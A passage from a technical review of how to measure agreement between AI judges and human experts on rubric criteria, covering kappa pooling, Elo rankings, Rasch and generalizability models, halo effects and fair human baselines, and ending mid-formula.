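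A rubric can also merge two criteria before scoring begins. All the judges except GPT-5 were too lenient towards irrelevant content, but they didn't show the same leniency towards missing information. Williams and colleagues point out that MedHELM, another medical benchmark, would not reveal this difference because it asks only about "completeness".

### Common and heavily weighted criteria

An overall score mostly reflects the criteria that apply to the most answers, so it can hide disagreement on a criterion that applies to only a few. Suppose 900 answers need plain language and 100 need a warning about side effects, and the expert and the judge each say "met" half the time on both criteria. They agree on 95% of the labels for plain language, a kappa of 0.90, and on 50% of the labels for the warning, a kappa of 0. Across all 1,000 labels, raw agreement is 90.5% and kappa is 0.81. That counts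 as "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale, even though the judge agrees with the expert on the warning no more often than chance.

Weights can also hide disagreement on a criterion. Suppose a correct diagnosis is worth nine points and a follow-up date is worth one. Answers meet each criterion half the time, and whether they meet one is unrelated to whether they meet the other. If a judge always agrees with the expert on the diagnosis but guesses on the follow-up date, its totals will still correlate at 0.99 with the expert's.

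A judge's totals can correlate highly with an expert's even if the judge always misses a heavily weighted criterion, as long as that criterion rarely applies. Suppose a useful explanation earns five points and appears in half of all answers, while a dangerous error loses nine points and appears in one answer in 100. A judge that recognises every useful explanation and misses every dangerous error still has totals that correlate at 0.94 with the expert's. The correlation stays high because the error, despite its weight, is too rare to cause much of the variation in the totals. Rubrics for medical or legal advice often include rare, serious errors, so a high correlation of totals is weak evidence that a judge can catch them.

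A criterion's weight may matter less than other differences that pooling hides. Rao and Callison-Burch compared two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 931 weighted criteria for reports by three AI research systems. Agreement (kappa) was 0.48 on criteria with a weight of one, 0.57 for two and 0.53 for three. It varied more with the system under test, from 0.65 for the weakest to 0.40 for the strongest, and fell to 0.31 on the strongest system's most important criteria. The comparison involved no humans, but it suggests that a judge checked on a mixture of good and bad systems may be much less dependable on the best ones.

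### From verdicts to rankings

Many benchmarks don't report scores at all. They turn pairwise verdicts into a ranking, often with Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each model gets one number, chosen so that a model with a lead of g points should win a share of comparisons equal to

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−g ÷ 400)).

Suppose experts prefer model A to model B on 60 of 100 questions, and so does an AI judge. Both then rank A first, with an Elo lead of about 70 points. But if the judge's choices are unrelated to the experts', we would expect the two to agree on only 52 questions (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Ratings also hide contradictions. If A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time, all three get the same rating, just as they would if nobody could tell them apart.

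In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested how well AI judges' scores on individual criteria predict their overall verdicts. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from chatbot users. Four judge models compared each answer with a baseline on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. If a judge had combined its five scores by a fixed formula, those scores would have predicted its verdict almost perfectly. On average, the scores left about 55% of the variation in verdicts unexplained. The share was 26% for GPT-4o-mini and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning turned off. After the conversion to Elo ratings, the same kind of formula explained 99.8% of the variation.

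Some of the 55% comes from judges following instructions rather than from inconsistency. The prompt told them to consider how much each criterion should count for the question at hand, so a judge could properly give safety more weight on a medical question, but a formula with fixed weights would treat this as unexplained. The 99.8% is also less surprising than it looks, because a ranking has one data point per model, averaged over hundreds of questions, and averaging removes both harmless noise and real contradictions. The study had no human verdicts for comparison, so it can't show whether the ranking was wrong, but it does show that a tidy ranking is not evidence that the judge applied the rubric.

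Feuer and colleagues found that the judges' scores on most pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.93, which is another problem that a longer table would not fix. The five scores from such a judge reflect little more than one opinion. The judge will match experts on a criterion only to the extent that their view of that criterion follows their general impression of the answer.

A study with human experts illustrates how a ranking can be reliable even when the verdicts on individual criteria are not. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write research plans. Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared its plans with those of the untrained version on 100 research goals, with three experts for each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. The experts also marked whether each plan met a list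 of criteria written for that goal, and three AI judges (GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) marked the same criteria.

Each judge agreed with the expert majority 89–98% of the time when the majority said "not met", but only 22–49% of the time when it said "met". The agreement on "not met" is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that failed 70% of criteria at random would match 70% of those labels. Goel and colleagues attribute the gap to criteria that a plan only partly meets, which the experts usually marked as met.

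The published figures imply that, for the trained model, the experts' majority judged about 84% of the criteria met and the AI judges' majority about 30%. For the untrained model, the figures are about 78% and 25%. Both panels therefore put the trained model about five percentage points ahead and would rank the two models in the same order. Yet the panels disagreed on more than half of the individual verdicts. This may be acceptable to a developer who only wants to know which model is better, but not to one who needs to know whether a particular plan meets a particular requirement.

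### Showing every criterion

The obvious remedy is a table with a row for each criterion. Goel and colleagues provide one for the experts' and judges' preferences between the two plans. The table below reproduces their figures and adds the unweighted mean over the five criteria.

| Which plan is better? | Kappa: GPT-5 | Kappa: Gemini | Kappa: Claude | Agreement: GPT-5 | Agreement: Gemini | Agreement: Claude |
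|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses requirements | 0.326 | 0.257 | −0.085 | 83.6% | 83.8% | 78.0% |
| Soundness | 0.317 | 0.034 | 0.045 | 80.5% | 77.3% | 69.6% |
| Clear to execute | 0.325 | 0.088 | 0.220 | 65.8% | 50.0% | 64.1% |
| Feasibility | 0.232 | 0.163 | 0.203 | 70.9% | 62.8% | 73.3% |
| Predicted outcomes | 0.407 | 0.012 | −0.045 | 78.6% | 75.6% | 55.4% |
| Mean of the five | 0.321 | 0.111 | 0.068 | 75.9% | 69.9% | 68.1% |
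| Overall preference | 0.441 | 0.269 | 0.076 | 75.3% | 73.9% | 50.0% |

The three judges' majority vote matched the experts' overall preference 69.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.30. Those figures don't show that Claude's kappa was below zero on two criteria, or that Gemini's was close to zero on two. Gemini's kappa for overall preference was also more than twice its average across the criteria.

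An unweighted mean gives rare and common criteria the same weight, so the 900 answers no longer outweigh the 100. The mean still needs to be reported with the range, because a mean of 0.32 could come from five similar values or from a mix of excellent and useless ones. GPT-5's kappas range from 0.23 to 0.41, and Claude's from −0.09 to 0.22.

Pooling the five criteria would have been misleading here. The experts preferred the trained model's plan 77% of the time on requirements but only 36% on feasibility, because its plans were more thorough and also more complicated. A judge that chose at random, matching only the experts' preference rate on each criterion, would get a pooled kappa of about 0.12, slightly more than Gemini's actual average.

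Some of the variation down a column is chance. The margin of error on the kappas for overall preference is about 0.2 either way, so GPT-5 may well be equally good on all five criteria. A simple test divides the difference between two kappas by its standard error. For a single kappa from n answers, a rough standard error is

SE = √(raw agreement × (1 − raw agreement) ÷ n) ÷ (1 − chance agreement),

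and for two criteria with separate sets of answers,

z = (kappa 1 − kappa 2) ÷ √(SE 1² + SE 2²).

A z above about 2 or below about −2 is unlikely to be due to chance. With evenly divided labels and 100 answers per criterion, kappas of 0.60 and 0.30 give a z of 2.4. With 30 answers per criterion, the same kappas give a z of 1.3, which is too small to conclude that the judge does worse on one criterion than the other.

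The same answers usually appear under every criterion, so the two kappas are not independent and the formula is only approximate. A bootstrap avoids this problem. The researcher draws answers at random from the sample, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the old one, keeping each answer's labels on all criteria together. The researcher then recalculates every kappa and the differences between them, and repeats the procedure several thousand times. If the middle 95% of the results for a difference exclude zero, the difference is probably real. When several answers respond to the same prompt, drawing whole prompts with all their answers is safer.

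Testing every pair of criteria produces false alarms. Eleven criteria make 55 pairs, and two or three of them would show a significant difference at the 5% level even if the judge were equally good on all 11. Holm's procedure, a standard correction, requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. *Agreement Without Alignment* uses it for a different question, whether rewriting a rubric changes the judges' consensus. Even a real difference in kappa can come from base rates alone, so it is worth running the same test on sensitivity and specificity before concluding that the judge misunderstands a criterion.

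### Are checkable criteria easier?

Judges plausibly agree better with people on criteria that anyone can check, such as whether a reply recommends a doctor, than on criteria that call for interpretation. The psychosis study fits this idea, and Reese and colleagues explain their results that way. Raters can easily see whether a reply recommends seeking help, but they have to decide what counts as embellishing a delusion. Williams and colleagues contrast their results with HealthBench, where OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria. HealthBench's criteria are specific yes-or-no statements, while the Rwandan clinicians rated broad qualities on a five-point scale. But the two studies also differ in their questions, experts and tests of equivalence, so the contrast is weak evidence that the type of criterion affects agreement.

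In other cases, the difference between criteria may come from the statistic used. Goel and colleagues write that agreement was generally higher on objective criteria such as addressing requirements (78–84%) than on subjective ones such as clarity of execution (50–66%). But kappa is higher on requirements only for Gemini. For GPT-5 it is practically the same on both criteria (0.326 and 0.325), and for Claude it is higher on clarity. The experts strongly preferred the trained model's plans on requirements, which makes high raw agreement easy to reach.

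Base rates can also make kappa exaggerate the gap between criteria that involve counting and those that depend on taste. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of information extracted from court decisions, two annotators reached a weighted kappa of 0.91 on a measure based on counting citations and −0.11 on the form of the summaries. Yet they gave identical scores for form 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. Nearly all the scores for form were 4 or 5, and when scores vary so little, kappa can be low even if annotators mostly agree.

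In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), fluency was the only one of four criteria on which both judges had negative agreement with experts, even though it ought to be one of the easier things to judge in a summary. Lopsided labels can't be the whole reason, because simple models trained to predict quality from the judges' internal activations reached an alpha of 0.42 to 0.60 on fluency. The activations apparently contained useful information about fluency that the judges' scores did not reflect.

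*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), by contrast, found high agreement on every criterion. Kappa between the AI judges and the combined labels of five experts was 0.77 on whether a proposed law came from memory, 0.82 on its validity and 0.84 (weighted) on its structure. These values were all within the range of agreement among the experts themselves.

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had three AI judges and 151 members of the public, not experts, rate how 25 language models behave. The two groups' ratings had a correlation of 0.63 on guardedness (how readily a model refuses or urges caution) but only 0.25 on deference. Verbosity ranked fourth of five traits, at 0.53, although with only 25 models the margins of error are wide and the order could easily change. The judges' verbosity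 ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for the public's, so people seem to have meant more by verbosity than length.

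## Is the judge stricter than the experts, or does it read the criterion differently?

Suppose experts' scores average 3.5 on each of three criteria, and two judges score the same answers.

| | Clarity | Accuracy | Safety | Overall offset | Remaining difference on each criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | | |
| Judge X | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | −0.5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Judge Y | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0 | +0.5, 0, −0.5 |

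Adding half a point to all of Judge X's scores brings its averages into line with the experts'. Judge Y already matches the experts' overall average, but it is too lenient on clarity and too strict on safety, so it needs a separate correction for each criterion.

No constant can correct a judge that gives its high scores to the wrong answers, as the chemistry judge probably did with partial credit.

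### The many-facet Rasch model

Simple averages work well if every rater scores every item on every criterion. But if each expert scores only some of the answers, an expert who happens to get the worst ones will look strict. The many-facet Rasch model, which researchers in education have long used to compare human examiners, deals with this by estimating the quality of the items and the strictness of the raters together:

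log(P(k) ÷ P(k − 1)) = item quality − rater severity − criterion severity − threshold for k.

P(k) is the probability that a rater gives the score k, so the left side is the log-odds of a score of k rather than k − 1. Criterion severity is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, and the threshold is how hard it is to get from k − 1 to k. All the terms are in logits.

In this example, an answer has a quality of 1.4, the criterion has a severity of 0.4 and the rater has a severity of 0. Scores run from 1 to 5, with thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The log-odds of a 4 rather than a 3 are 1.4 − 0 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.5, so a 4 is about 1.65 times as likely as a 3. Repeating this calculation for each pair of adjacent scores gives the probability of every score. The second row shows a rater one logit stricter.

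| Rater severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 5.7% | 25.7% | 42.4% | 25.7% | 3.87 |
| 1 | 5.4% | 24.4% | 40.3% | 24.4% | 5.4% | 3.00 |

The expected score is the average of the five scores, weighted by their probabilities. The residual is the difference between the score a rater actually gave and the expected one:

residual = observed score − expected score.

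If both raters give the answer a 3, the residual is −0.87 for the lenient rater and 0 for the strict one, because a 3 is unusually low for the first but typical of the second. Cong and colleagues calculate the "residual hardness" of each cell by averaging the absolute values of these residuals.

So far, the model gives each rater a single severity for all criteria. To allow for judges like Y, researchers also subtract a rater-by-criterion term on the right side. A positive value means the judge is stricter on this criterion than its overall severity would predict, and a negative value means it is more lenient. A value of 1 cuts the odds of each higher score to about 37% of what they would otherwise be. Judge X's terms would all be close to zero, while Y's would be negative for clarity and positive for safety. Without this term, Y's leniency and strictness end up in the residuals. Cong and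 colleagues leave it out, so some of their residual hardness may come from raters who are consistently strict on one criterion.

Comparing the severity of judges and experts also requires a shared zero point. Researchers can set one by fitting a single model to experts and judges together, or by fixing the item qualities and criterion severities at values estimated from human scores. If they fit two separate models, each has its own zero, and the severities can't be compared directly.

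### Nine judges and ten questions about hate speech

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applied the model to the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people rated 50,070 social media comments. For each comment, the raters answered ten questions, which serve as the criteria. The questions range from mild, such as whether the comment is disrespectful, to extreme, such as whether it calls for killing a large group. Nine language models answered the same questions about 70 comments that each had more than 200 human ratings. A higher score means a more hateful comment, so a "severe" rater here is one who seldom sees hate.

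All nine judges were less severe than the median human, with estimates from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. For the same comment and question, Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent answers were about three times those of GPT-5.4.

One correction for each judge would not be enough, because 30 of the 90 rater-by-criterion terms were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce only about nine even at 10%, the loosest threshold the researchers marked. All nine judges were more likely to call a comment hate speech than their overall severity predicted. They were generally less likely to say that a comment dehumanized people, called for violence or called for genocide. For one comment about disabled people, about 88% of both humans and judges said it called for violence. But 75% of the humans said it also called for genocide, and only one of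 the nine judges agreed. Correcting for the judges' overall readiness to see hate would lower their ratings on every question, which would move them further from the humans on the genocide question.

Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the judges read the extreme questions more literally than people do. They also suspect that safety training leads the judges to apply the general label "hate speech" to any negative remark near a mention of a protected group, though they didn't test this.

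The model also revealed a problem with the answer scale that agreement statistics missed. Each threshold should be higher than the one before, since a comment should have to be more hateful to get "strongly agree" than "agree". On the question about violence, the judges' thresholds were out of order, although Krippendorff's alpha among the judges was a respectable 0.76. When two neighbouring thresholds are reversed, the answer between them is never the most likely one, however hateful the comment, so the scale has fewer useful answers than it appears to. Human ratings had a similar problem on the genocide question, whose five answers were eventually reduced to two in the corpus.

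Severity depends on the prompt as well as the judge. When the researchers reversed the order of the questions, four judges became significantly more severe, and GPT-OSS 120B's odds of choosing a more hateful answer fell by almost half. MiniMax M2.5's severity went from −0.40 to −1.03 when it answered each question in a separate call.

### The direction of the mismatches

Rao and Callison-Burch compared the verdicts of the two judges that marked reports by AI research systems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The judges differed on 600 of 2,793 verdicts. In 452 of those cases (75%), Gemini's verdict was "met" and Claude's was "not met".

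If the only difference between the judges were that Claude is stricter, Claude would be the harsher one in all 600 mismatches. The 148 in which it was more lenient must have another cause, such as random variation or a different reading of the criterion. If such causes are equally likely to produce a mismatch in either direction, they account for about 296 of the 600, and the difference in strictness accounts for only the other 304, or about half.

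Gemini's average score was 0.15 higher than Claude's for OpenAI's system but only 0.04 higher for Grok's. The judges also disagreed more often on criteria that called for critical analysis (28%) than overall (21.5%). No expert checked the disputed verdicts, so it is unclear whether Gemini was too lenient or Claude too strict.

### Severity that correlation cannot detect

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested 12 judges on essays and registered the hypotheses before collecting the data. The main set is 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Each essay gets up to 200 points on each of five criteria. Each judge scored every essay three times.

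The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 below. Yet all 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation but averaged 147 points below the human scores. A team that chose its judge by correlation would therefore not know how many students that judge would fail.

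The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, and nobody knows who gave them. The zero point is therefore uncertain, but the 219-point spread among the judges doesn't depend on it. In a second set of 1,400 English essays, the average scores from two trained raters differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spanned 15–33%. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with a single pair of humans isn't quite fair, but the standard deviation of severity was also 8 to 15 times as large among the judges as among the humans.

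A judge's severity may also depend on the essay's quality. On the Portuguese essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 below it for the strongest. Much of this could be regression to the mean. Some essays are in the top fifth only because a human scored them too generously, so a second rater would tend to give them lower scores.

Sunkavalli checked this on the English essays by grouping them by one human's scores and comparing the judges with the other human. In two of the four sets, the judges were still relatively generous to weak essays and harsh on strong ones. In one set the pattern disappeared, and in another it reversed. This is one reason subtracting a judge's average offset may not be enough. On the Portuguese essays, subtracting the offset reduced the typical error only from 191 points to 160.

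An offset can also go out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 133 points stricter than Sonnet 4.5, so a school that upgraded would see its students' results drop even if their writing had not changed.

### Generalizability theory

The Rasch model estimates how severe each rater is. Generalizability theory, another method from educational measurement, instead estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. For a full table of items, raters and criteria, each score is the overall mean plus one effect for each of these sources:

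| Source of variation | What a large value means |
|---|---|
| Item | Some answers are better overall |
| Rater | Some raters are stricter on everything, like judge X |
| Criterion | Some criteria are harder to satisfy |
| Item × criterion | Answers have different strengths and weaknesses |
| Item × rater | Raters disagree about which answers are better overall |
| Rater × criterion | Raters are strict on different criteria, like judge Y |
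| Remainder | Raters disagree about particular answers on particular criteria, or their scores vary at random |

The remainder is the most useful part for checking whether a judge misreads a criterion, but it mixes real disagreement with noise. Having the judge score each cell several times separates the two. Repeated scoring is cheap with a language model but rarely practical with experts.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, demonstrates the method with simulated ratings. Three judges score 120 English learners' written requests, using four wordings of the same prompt and five runs of each. The tutorial does not include criteria as a source of variation. Real differences between the requests account for 67.5% of the variance. The judges' disagreement about which requests are better adds 9.5%, variation between runs 6.7%, and differences in the judges' severity 4.8%.

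The generalizability coefficient is the share of variance that reflects real differences between items, after leaving out anything that shifts all the scores equally:

G = item variance ÷ (item variance + variance from everything that reorders the items).

For one judge, one prompt and one run, this is 1.089 ÷ (1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108) = 0.74. The four smaller numbers are, in order, for differences in how prompts rank the requests, differences in how judges rank them, particular combinations of judge and prompt, and differences between runs.

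Repeated runs of the same judge and prompt had a typical alpha of 0.93. This alpha measures consistency between runs, so an odd preference that the judge shows in every run counts as reliability. Averaging five runs of one judge raises G only to 0.78, while averaging one run from each of three judges raises it to 0.87.

G is the right figure for ranking items. If the scores themselves matter, as with a pass mark, differences in severity also count as error, and the coefficient for a single run falls from 0.74 to 0.67. In Sunkavalli's real essay scores, essays account for 57% of the variance, the judges' severity for 17%, disagreement about particular essays for 14% and runs for 8%. The same formulas give about 0.72 for ranking essays on the same topic and 0.59 for the scores themselves. That analysis used total scores, so it can't show whether any judge was stricter on one criterion than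 another.

A high G doesn't mean the scores are right. Kishore built a preference for longer answers into all three simulated judges. Because the judges shared this preference, the method counted it as a real difference between the answers. Their combined scores still passed the usual tests of agreement with humans.

### Halo

Halo is the tendency for one overall impression to influence the scores on every criterion. High correlations between criteria, like those above 0.93 that Feuer and colleagues found, suggest halo but don't prove it, because a student who argues well often writes well too. Correlations between residuals are better evidence, because the Rasch model has already accounted for the essay's overall quality and the judge's severity. If a judge's score for grammar is higher than expected whenever its score for argument is, one impression probably influenced both.

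Sunkavalli first compared the judges' residuals on the Portuguese essays with the trained raters' residuals on the English ones. The average correlation was 0.26 for the judges and 0.15 for the humans, a gap just large enough to pass a test chosen in advance. But when the judges scored two sets of the English essays on the same criteria as the humans, the humans' correlations were higher. The judges' median correlation was 0.19 on one set and 0.37 on the other, while the two humans had 0.36 and 0.47 on the first and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second.

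The humans' scores were the same in both comparisons, but their correlations rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59 because the second analysis fitted humans and judges together. Halo figures from different studies are therefore not comparable, and it remains unclear whether judges are more prone to halo than people. There is clearer evidence that scoring each criterion in a separate call reduces it. When six of the cheaper judges did this, their median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

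*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* tested for halo in SummEval by calculating alpha between the scores for different criteria. The average was 0.45 for crowdworkers, who seem to have judged much the same quality under all four criteria, but only 0.05 for experts, 0.10 for Gemma 3 and 0.06 for Qwen 3.5. This suggests the judges separate the criteria about as sharply as experts do. But alpha also falls when a rater scores one criterion lower than another, even if the two scores rise and fall together. Gemma's alpha between consistency and fluency was −0.42, at least partly because it gave high scores for consistency and low ones for fluency. Ordinary correlations would be a cleaner test of halo, since a constant gap between criteria doesn't affect them.

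### Poor scores from useful information

Both judges had negative agreement with the experts on fluency (alphas of −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen), and their main problem was that they usually scored summaries lower than the experts did. The experts' median score was 5 for 86% of the summaries. Gemma matched the experts on only 13% of summaries and Qwen on 25%. The judges still had some ability to tell better summaries from worse ones, since the rank correlations between their unrounded scores and the experts' were positive, at 0.25 for Gemma and 0.30 for Qwen.

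Simple models called probes, trained on the judges' internal activations and expert scores for 1,280 summaries, reached alphas of 0.42 to 0.60. The judges were given no expert scores, so the researchers trained another simple model on the same expert scores, using only the probabilities the judge assigned to the five possible scores. Alpha rose to 0.38 for Gemma and 0.39 for Qwen, compared with 0.56 and 0.60 for the probes that used the activation features most closely linked to quality.

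Learning how the experts use the scale thus accounts for about 82% of the improvement for Gemma and 71% for Qwen. The activations contained some information that the scores did not, though this doesn't show that the judges used it. A very low alpha may reflect poor use of the scale rather than a lack of ability, which someone choosing a judge can easily check by looking at the rank correlation.

The prompt may explain some of the low scores. It listed formatting problems and capitalization errors as faults to look for, and the summaries in SummEval are all in lower case. The experts had a similar definition but seem to have ignored the missing capitals. If the judges deducted points for them, they read the criterion more literally than the experts did. But because every summary had the same fault, the deductions would look just like severity, and a correction based on these summaries would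 make the judges' scores too high for summaries with normal capitals. It can be impossible to tell severity from a different reading of the criterion until the judge scores a different kind of text.

### What can break these models

The basic Rasch model gives each item a single quality level, so it poorly describes a summary that is well written but false. Even if every rater gives the summary a 5 for fluency and a 1 for consistency, the model predicts middling scores on both, and the residuals are large. Large residuals therefore do not prove that the raters disagree. Fitting a separate model to each criterion avoids this problem but requires enough raters for each item.

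The model also assumes that scores are independent after accounting for quality, severity and thresholds. Halo and repeated runs of one judge both violate this assumption. In Sunkavalli's data, a fit statistic that should be close to 1 ranged from 0.11 to 0.78, so the scores were much more predictable than the model allows. Sunkavalli therefore used the model descriptively and checked it against simple averages, which ranked the judges in the same order of severity. Those averages are a good place to start when the table of scores is complete.

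Another assumption is that the criteria work the same way for all raters. Sachdeva and Boudol tested it by fitting a new scale to the nine judges' ratings alone. The new scale ranked the comments much as the human scale did, with a correlation of 0.92, but the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide were further apart on it. A judge's position on the human scale may therefore be misleading for the most extreme comments.

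Generalizability theory treats the steps of a scale as equal, which is doubtful when most scores are at the top. It also requires more judges than most studies have. Kishore used only three, and the estimated variance in severity was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Researchers can avoid relying on that estimate by limiting their conclusions to the judges they tested. This raises G from 0.93 to 0.98 for three judges and four prompts, but the higher figure can't be used to predict how a different judge would score the same answers.

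## How much agreement with humans should be expected of a judge?

Experts often disagree when they apply the same criterion to the same answers, and no judge can agree with two experts who give different labels. A judge's agreement with humans should therefore be compared with how well humans agree with each other on that criterion. In SummEval, Narayanan found that the open model Qwen2.5-32B had almost the same correlation with the experts' average scores on consistency (0.61) as on relevance (0.59). But the correlation between one expert's scores and the average of the other two experts' scores was 0.93 on consistency and 0.60 on relevance. The judge was about as good as an expert at predicting the experts' relevance scores, but much worse at predicting their consistency scores.

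### A fair human baseline

Many studies compare the judge's agreement with the pooled label to the agreement between two humans. This favours the judge, because pooling removes some of the individual raters' errors. Suppose a yes-or-no criterion has a correct label, and each human gives it 80% of the time, with independent errors. Two humans then agree on 68% of answers (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The majority of three humans is correct about 90% of the time, so a judge as accurate as one human agrees with that majority on 74% of answers and looks six points better than a human. Even a judge that is right only 73% of the time would agree with the majority on 68% of answers and seem to match the humans. The fair comparison is with a fourth human, who would also agree with the majority on 74% of answers.

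He and colleagues measure the gap between humans and a judge in three ways:

raw gap = agreement among the humans − judge's agreement with the pooled label,

matched gap = a held-out human's agreement with the other humans' pooled label − judge's agreement with the pooled label,

pairwise gap = average agreement between two humans − average agreement between the judge and one human.

Agreement is measured with Krippendorff's alpha for ordered scores, and the pooled label is the median. A positive gap means the humans' agreement is higher than the judge's. For the matched gap, each human rater is held out in turn, and a single alpha is calculated over all the resulting pairs of scores. The pairwise gap uses no pooling and treats the judge as one more rater.

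The researchers applied these measures to the best judge from each of three earlier studies. GPT-4-turbo had scored 1,163 summaries of Java and Python code, GPT-4 had scored 400 commit messages, and Mistral Large had scored the readability of 124 pieces of Java code, which nine students had also rated.

| Criterion | Among humans | Judge and pooled label | Raw gap | Held-out human | Matched gap | Pairwise gap |
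|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content adequacy (Java) | 0.81 | 0.58 | +0.23 | 0.84 | +0.26 | +0.25 |
| Conciseness (Java) | 0.54 | 0.45 | +0.09 | 0.56 | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| Fluency (Java) | 0.49 | 0.22 | +0.27 | 0.52 | +0.30 | +0.31 |
| Content adequacy (Python) | 0.69 | 0.63 | +0.06 | 0.75 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| Conciseness (Python) | 0.50 | 0.32 | +0.18 | 0.54 | +0.22 | +0.20 |
| Fluency (Python) | 0.50 | 0.41 | +0.09 | 0.56 | +0.15 | +0.16 |
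| Commit message: what changed | 0.57 | 0.41 | +0.16 | 0.65 | +0.24 | +0.17 |
| Commit message: why | 0.69 | 0.75 | −0.05 | 0.78 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| Readability | 0.23 | 0.28 | −0.05 | 0.40 | +0.12 | +0.07 |

The best published judges fall below the matched baseline on all nine rows, although the shortfall on readability could be due to chance. They appear to beat humans only on the raw gap, and only at judging readability and how well a commit message explains the reason for a change. The size of the shortfall depends heavily on the criterion. GPT-4 is nearly as good as a held-out human at judging whether a message explains why a change was made (0.75 against 0.78), but on the same 400 messages it is much worse at judging whether they describe what changed (0.41 against 0.65).

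The matched gap isn't perfectly fair either, because the held-out human is compared with the median of one fewer rater than the judge is. With three raters, that is the median of only two, which removes little noise, so the held-out figures for code summaries are barely higher than the figures among humans. The pairwise gap avoids this problem, and it favours the humans in every row.

Three later models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better. They scored 0.60–0.64 on why a change was made, below the older GPT-4. He and colleagues reused the prompts from the original studies, so prompts written for the later models might do better. They also tested two systems that combine several agents, CodeVisionary and SE-Jury, both running on GPT-5.4-mini. These scored 0.52 and 0.46 on readability, above the held-out student's 0.40, but the differences were not significant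 in the main analysis. SE-Jury scored only −0.04 on why a change was made, so doing well on one criterion did not reliably mean doing well on another.

### When judges seem better than people

*Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposed grouping items by how closely the human raters agree and reporting the judge's agreement separately for each group. It showed that on disputed items a judge can agree with the majority label more closely than the humans agree with each other.

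He and colleagues adopted this idea and added the matched baseline. They sort items into high, partial and low consensus, with a different rule for each dataset. A code summary has high consensus if all three raters gave it the same score, partial if two did, and low if all three scores differed. A commit message has high consensus if its six raters gave identical scores, partial if the scores span one point, and low if they span two or more. Nine students rated readability, and they are rarely unanimous, so "high" there means that at least five gave the median score, and "low" that fewer than three did. Low-consensus items make up 3–12% of the code summaries, depending on the criterion, but 45–50% of the commit messages.

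On the most contested code summaries, GPT-4-turbo appears to outperform a human rater. For the content adequacy of Python summaries, its alpha with the pooled label was 0.41, compared with −0.02 for a held-out human. Its lead was also 0.43 for Java.

However, picking items because these particular humans disagreed about them guarantees that their agreement with each other will be low. Suppose two experts label a set of answers "met" or "not met", and a researcher keeps only the answers on which they differ. The experts now agree with each other 0% of the time. Any third rater, even one that labels at random, must side with one expert on every answer, so its agreement with the two experts averages 50%.

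To measure this effect, the researchers held out one human rater, used the other two to decide which summaries were contested, and scored the held-out rater as they would score a judge. The held-out rater also seemed superhuman, with a gap of −0.48 for Java and −0.39 for Python. On the same summaries and against the same two raters, GPT-4-turbo's gaps were smaller, at −0.26 and −0.30. GPT-4-turbo's apparent superiority is therefore not evidence that it judges contested summaries better than people do.

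The commit messages have six raters, which allows a split-panel control. Three raters decide which messages are contested, and the other three provide both the human baseline and the pooled label. Results are averaged over all 20 ways of dividing the six, so they don't depend on a single split. For contested messages on the "why" criterion, GPT-4's raw gap was −0.24, a large lead over the humans. The matched gap was −0.06, which was not significant, and the split-panel gap was −0.03. GPT-4 kept a small, significant lead (−0.07) only in the pairwise comparison, which does not remove the selection effect.

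Selecting high-consensus items also favours the humans. If all six raters gave a message the same score, a held-out rater must agree perfectly with the rest, so the human baseline is 1.00 by construction. When only the other five raters' scores were used to select high-consensus messages, the baseline fell to 0.93 for what changed and 0.76 for why. GPT-4's agreement was still significantly lower on both. On high-consensus readability items, though, a similar check cut Mistral Large's shortfall from 0.27 to 0.13, which was no longer significant.

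### Human-Ceiling Agreement

Separate results for each group are awkward when someone needs to rank a dozen judges on a criterion. For this purpose, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA), which is 0 for a judge that scores at random and 1 for a judge as close to individual raters as they are to each other. The random scorer draws from all the human scores on that criterion, so it knows how common each score is but nothing about the item. For each item,

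weight = random scorer's average distance from the humans − humans' average distance from each other,

with a negative weight counted as 0. Then

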